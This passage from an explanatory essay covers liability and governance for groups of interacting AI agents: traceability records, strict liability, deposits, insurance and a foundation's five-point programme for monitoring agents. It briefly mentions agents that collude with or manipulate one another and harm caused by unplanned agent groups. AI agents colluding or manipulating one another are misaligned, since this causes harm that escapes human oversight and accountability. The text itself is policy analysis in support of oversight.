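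A record of what the agents passed to one another is just as important. Srinivasan (2026) argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website that without one, a victim can hardly prove which agent in a chain of delegation caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the blame. She wants developers to build traceability into the infrastructure because reconstructing events afterwards has repeatedly failed in fields such as automated trading.

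Good records help identify a culprit, but with emergent agency there may not be one. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure. A complete log of the moderation bots might show that each one did its job properly at every step. If a thousand companies had owned the bots, a court with that log would know exactly what happened but still have no obvious defendant.

Under company law, a court can hold a firm liable for harm without deciding which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a sign that the problem of collective liability is tractable, provided that lawyers and engineers create similar structures for groups of agents. The comparison works well for a planned team of agents, which somebody could register and insure, but badly for a group that nobody planned. A firm has a name, assets and directors before it harms anyone, whereas an unplanned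 group has no money to pay damages and may have lost half its members by the time of the trial.

Lawmakers could instead decide in advance who pays. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a workshop where participants favoured rules that assign responsibility for each stage of an agent's life, from configuring its model to deploying it. One such rule is strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Those stages don't include the formation of a group, so lawmakers would have to add a rule for whoever connects agents or runs the place where they interact.

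Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. This would miss harm caused by a group whose members had all behaved well. They also propose a common insurance fund, which could compensate victims without anyone proving that the group was an agent or that a particular member was to blame, but it wouldn't stop the group from causing harm.

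The Cooperative AI Foundation took up these questions in a memo of September 2026, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which grew out of a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which announced it, gives five areas for action:

- **Identify:** develop standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that people can trace actions and hold someone accountable.
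- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or manipulate one another.
- **Monitor:** watch continuously, and contain problems automatically at the speed at which AI systems act.
- **Report:** find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

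All five would be useful whether emergent agency is a risk factor or a failure, but they differ in how easily many owners could share the work. Each owner can register its own agents, report its own incidents and buy its own insurance, but it can't test or monitor a group whose other members it can't see. The foundation evidently regards the division of labour as unsettled. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) describes a seminar that the foundation held the same month to discuss which actors were best placed to carry out each of the five.

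The risk-factor label is more useful for duties that fall on owners. A regulator can tell a thousand companies to limit how long their agents run or which shared files they can change, and each company can comply without knowing what the others' agents are doing. If the regulator tells them to respond to a collective agent, each can withdraw only its own agents, and the rest may carry on. That duty has to go to someone who can act on the whole group, such as a marketplace operator, and in an open environment there may be nobody who can.
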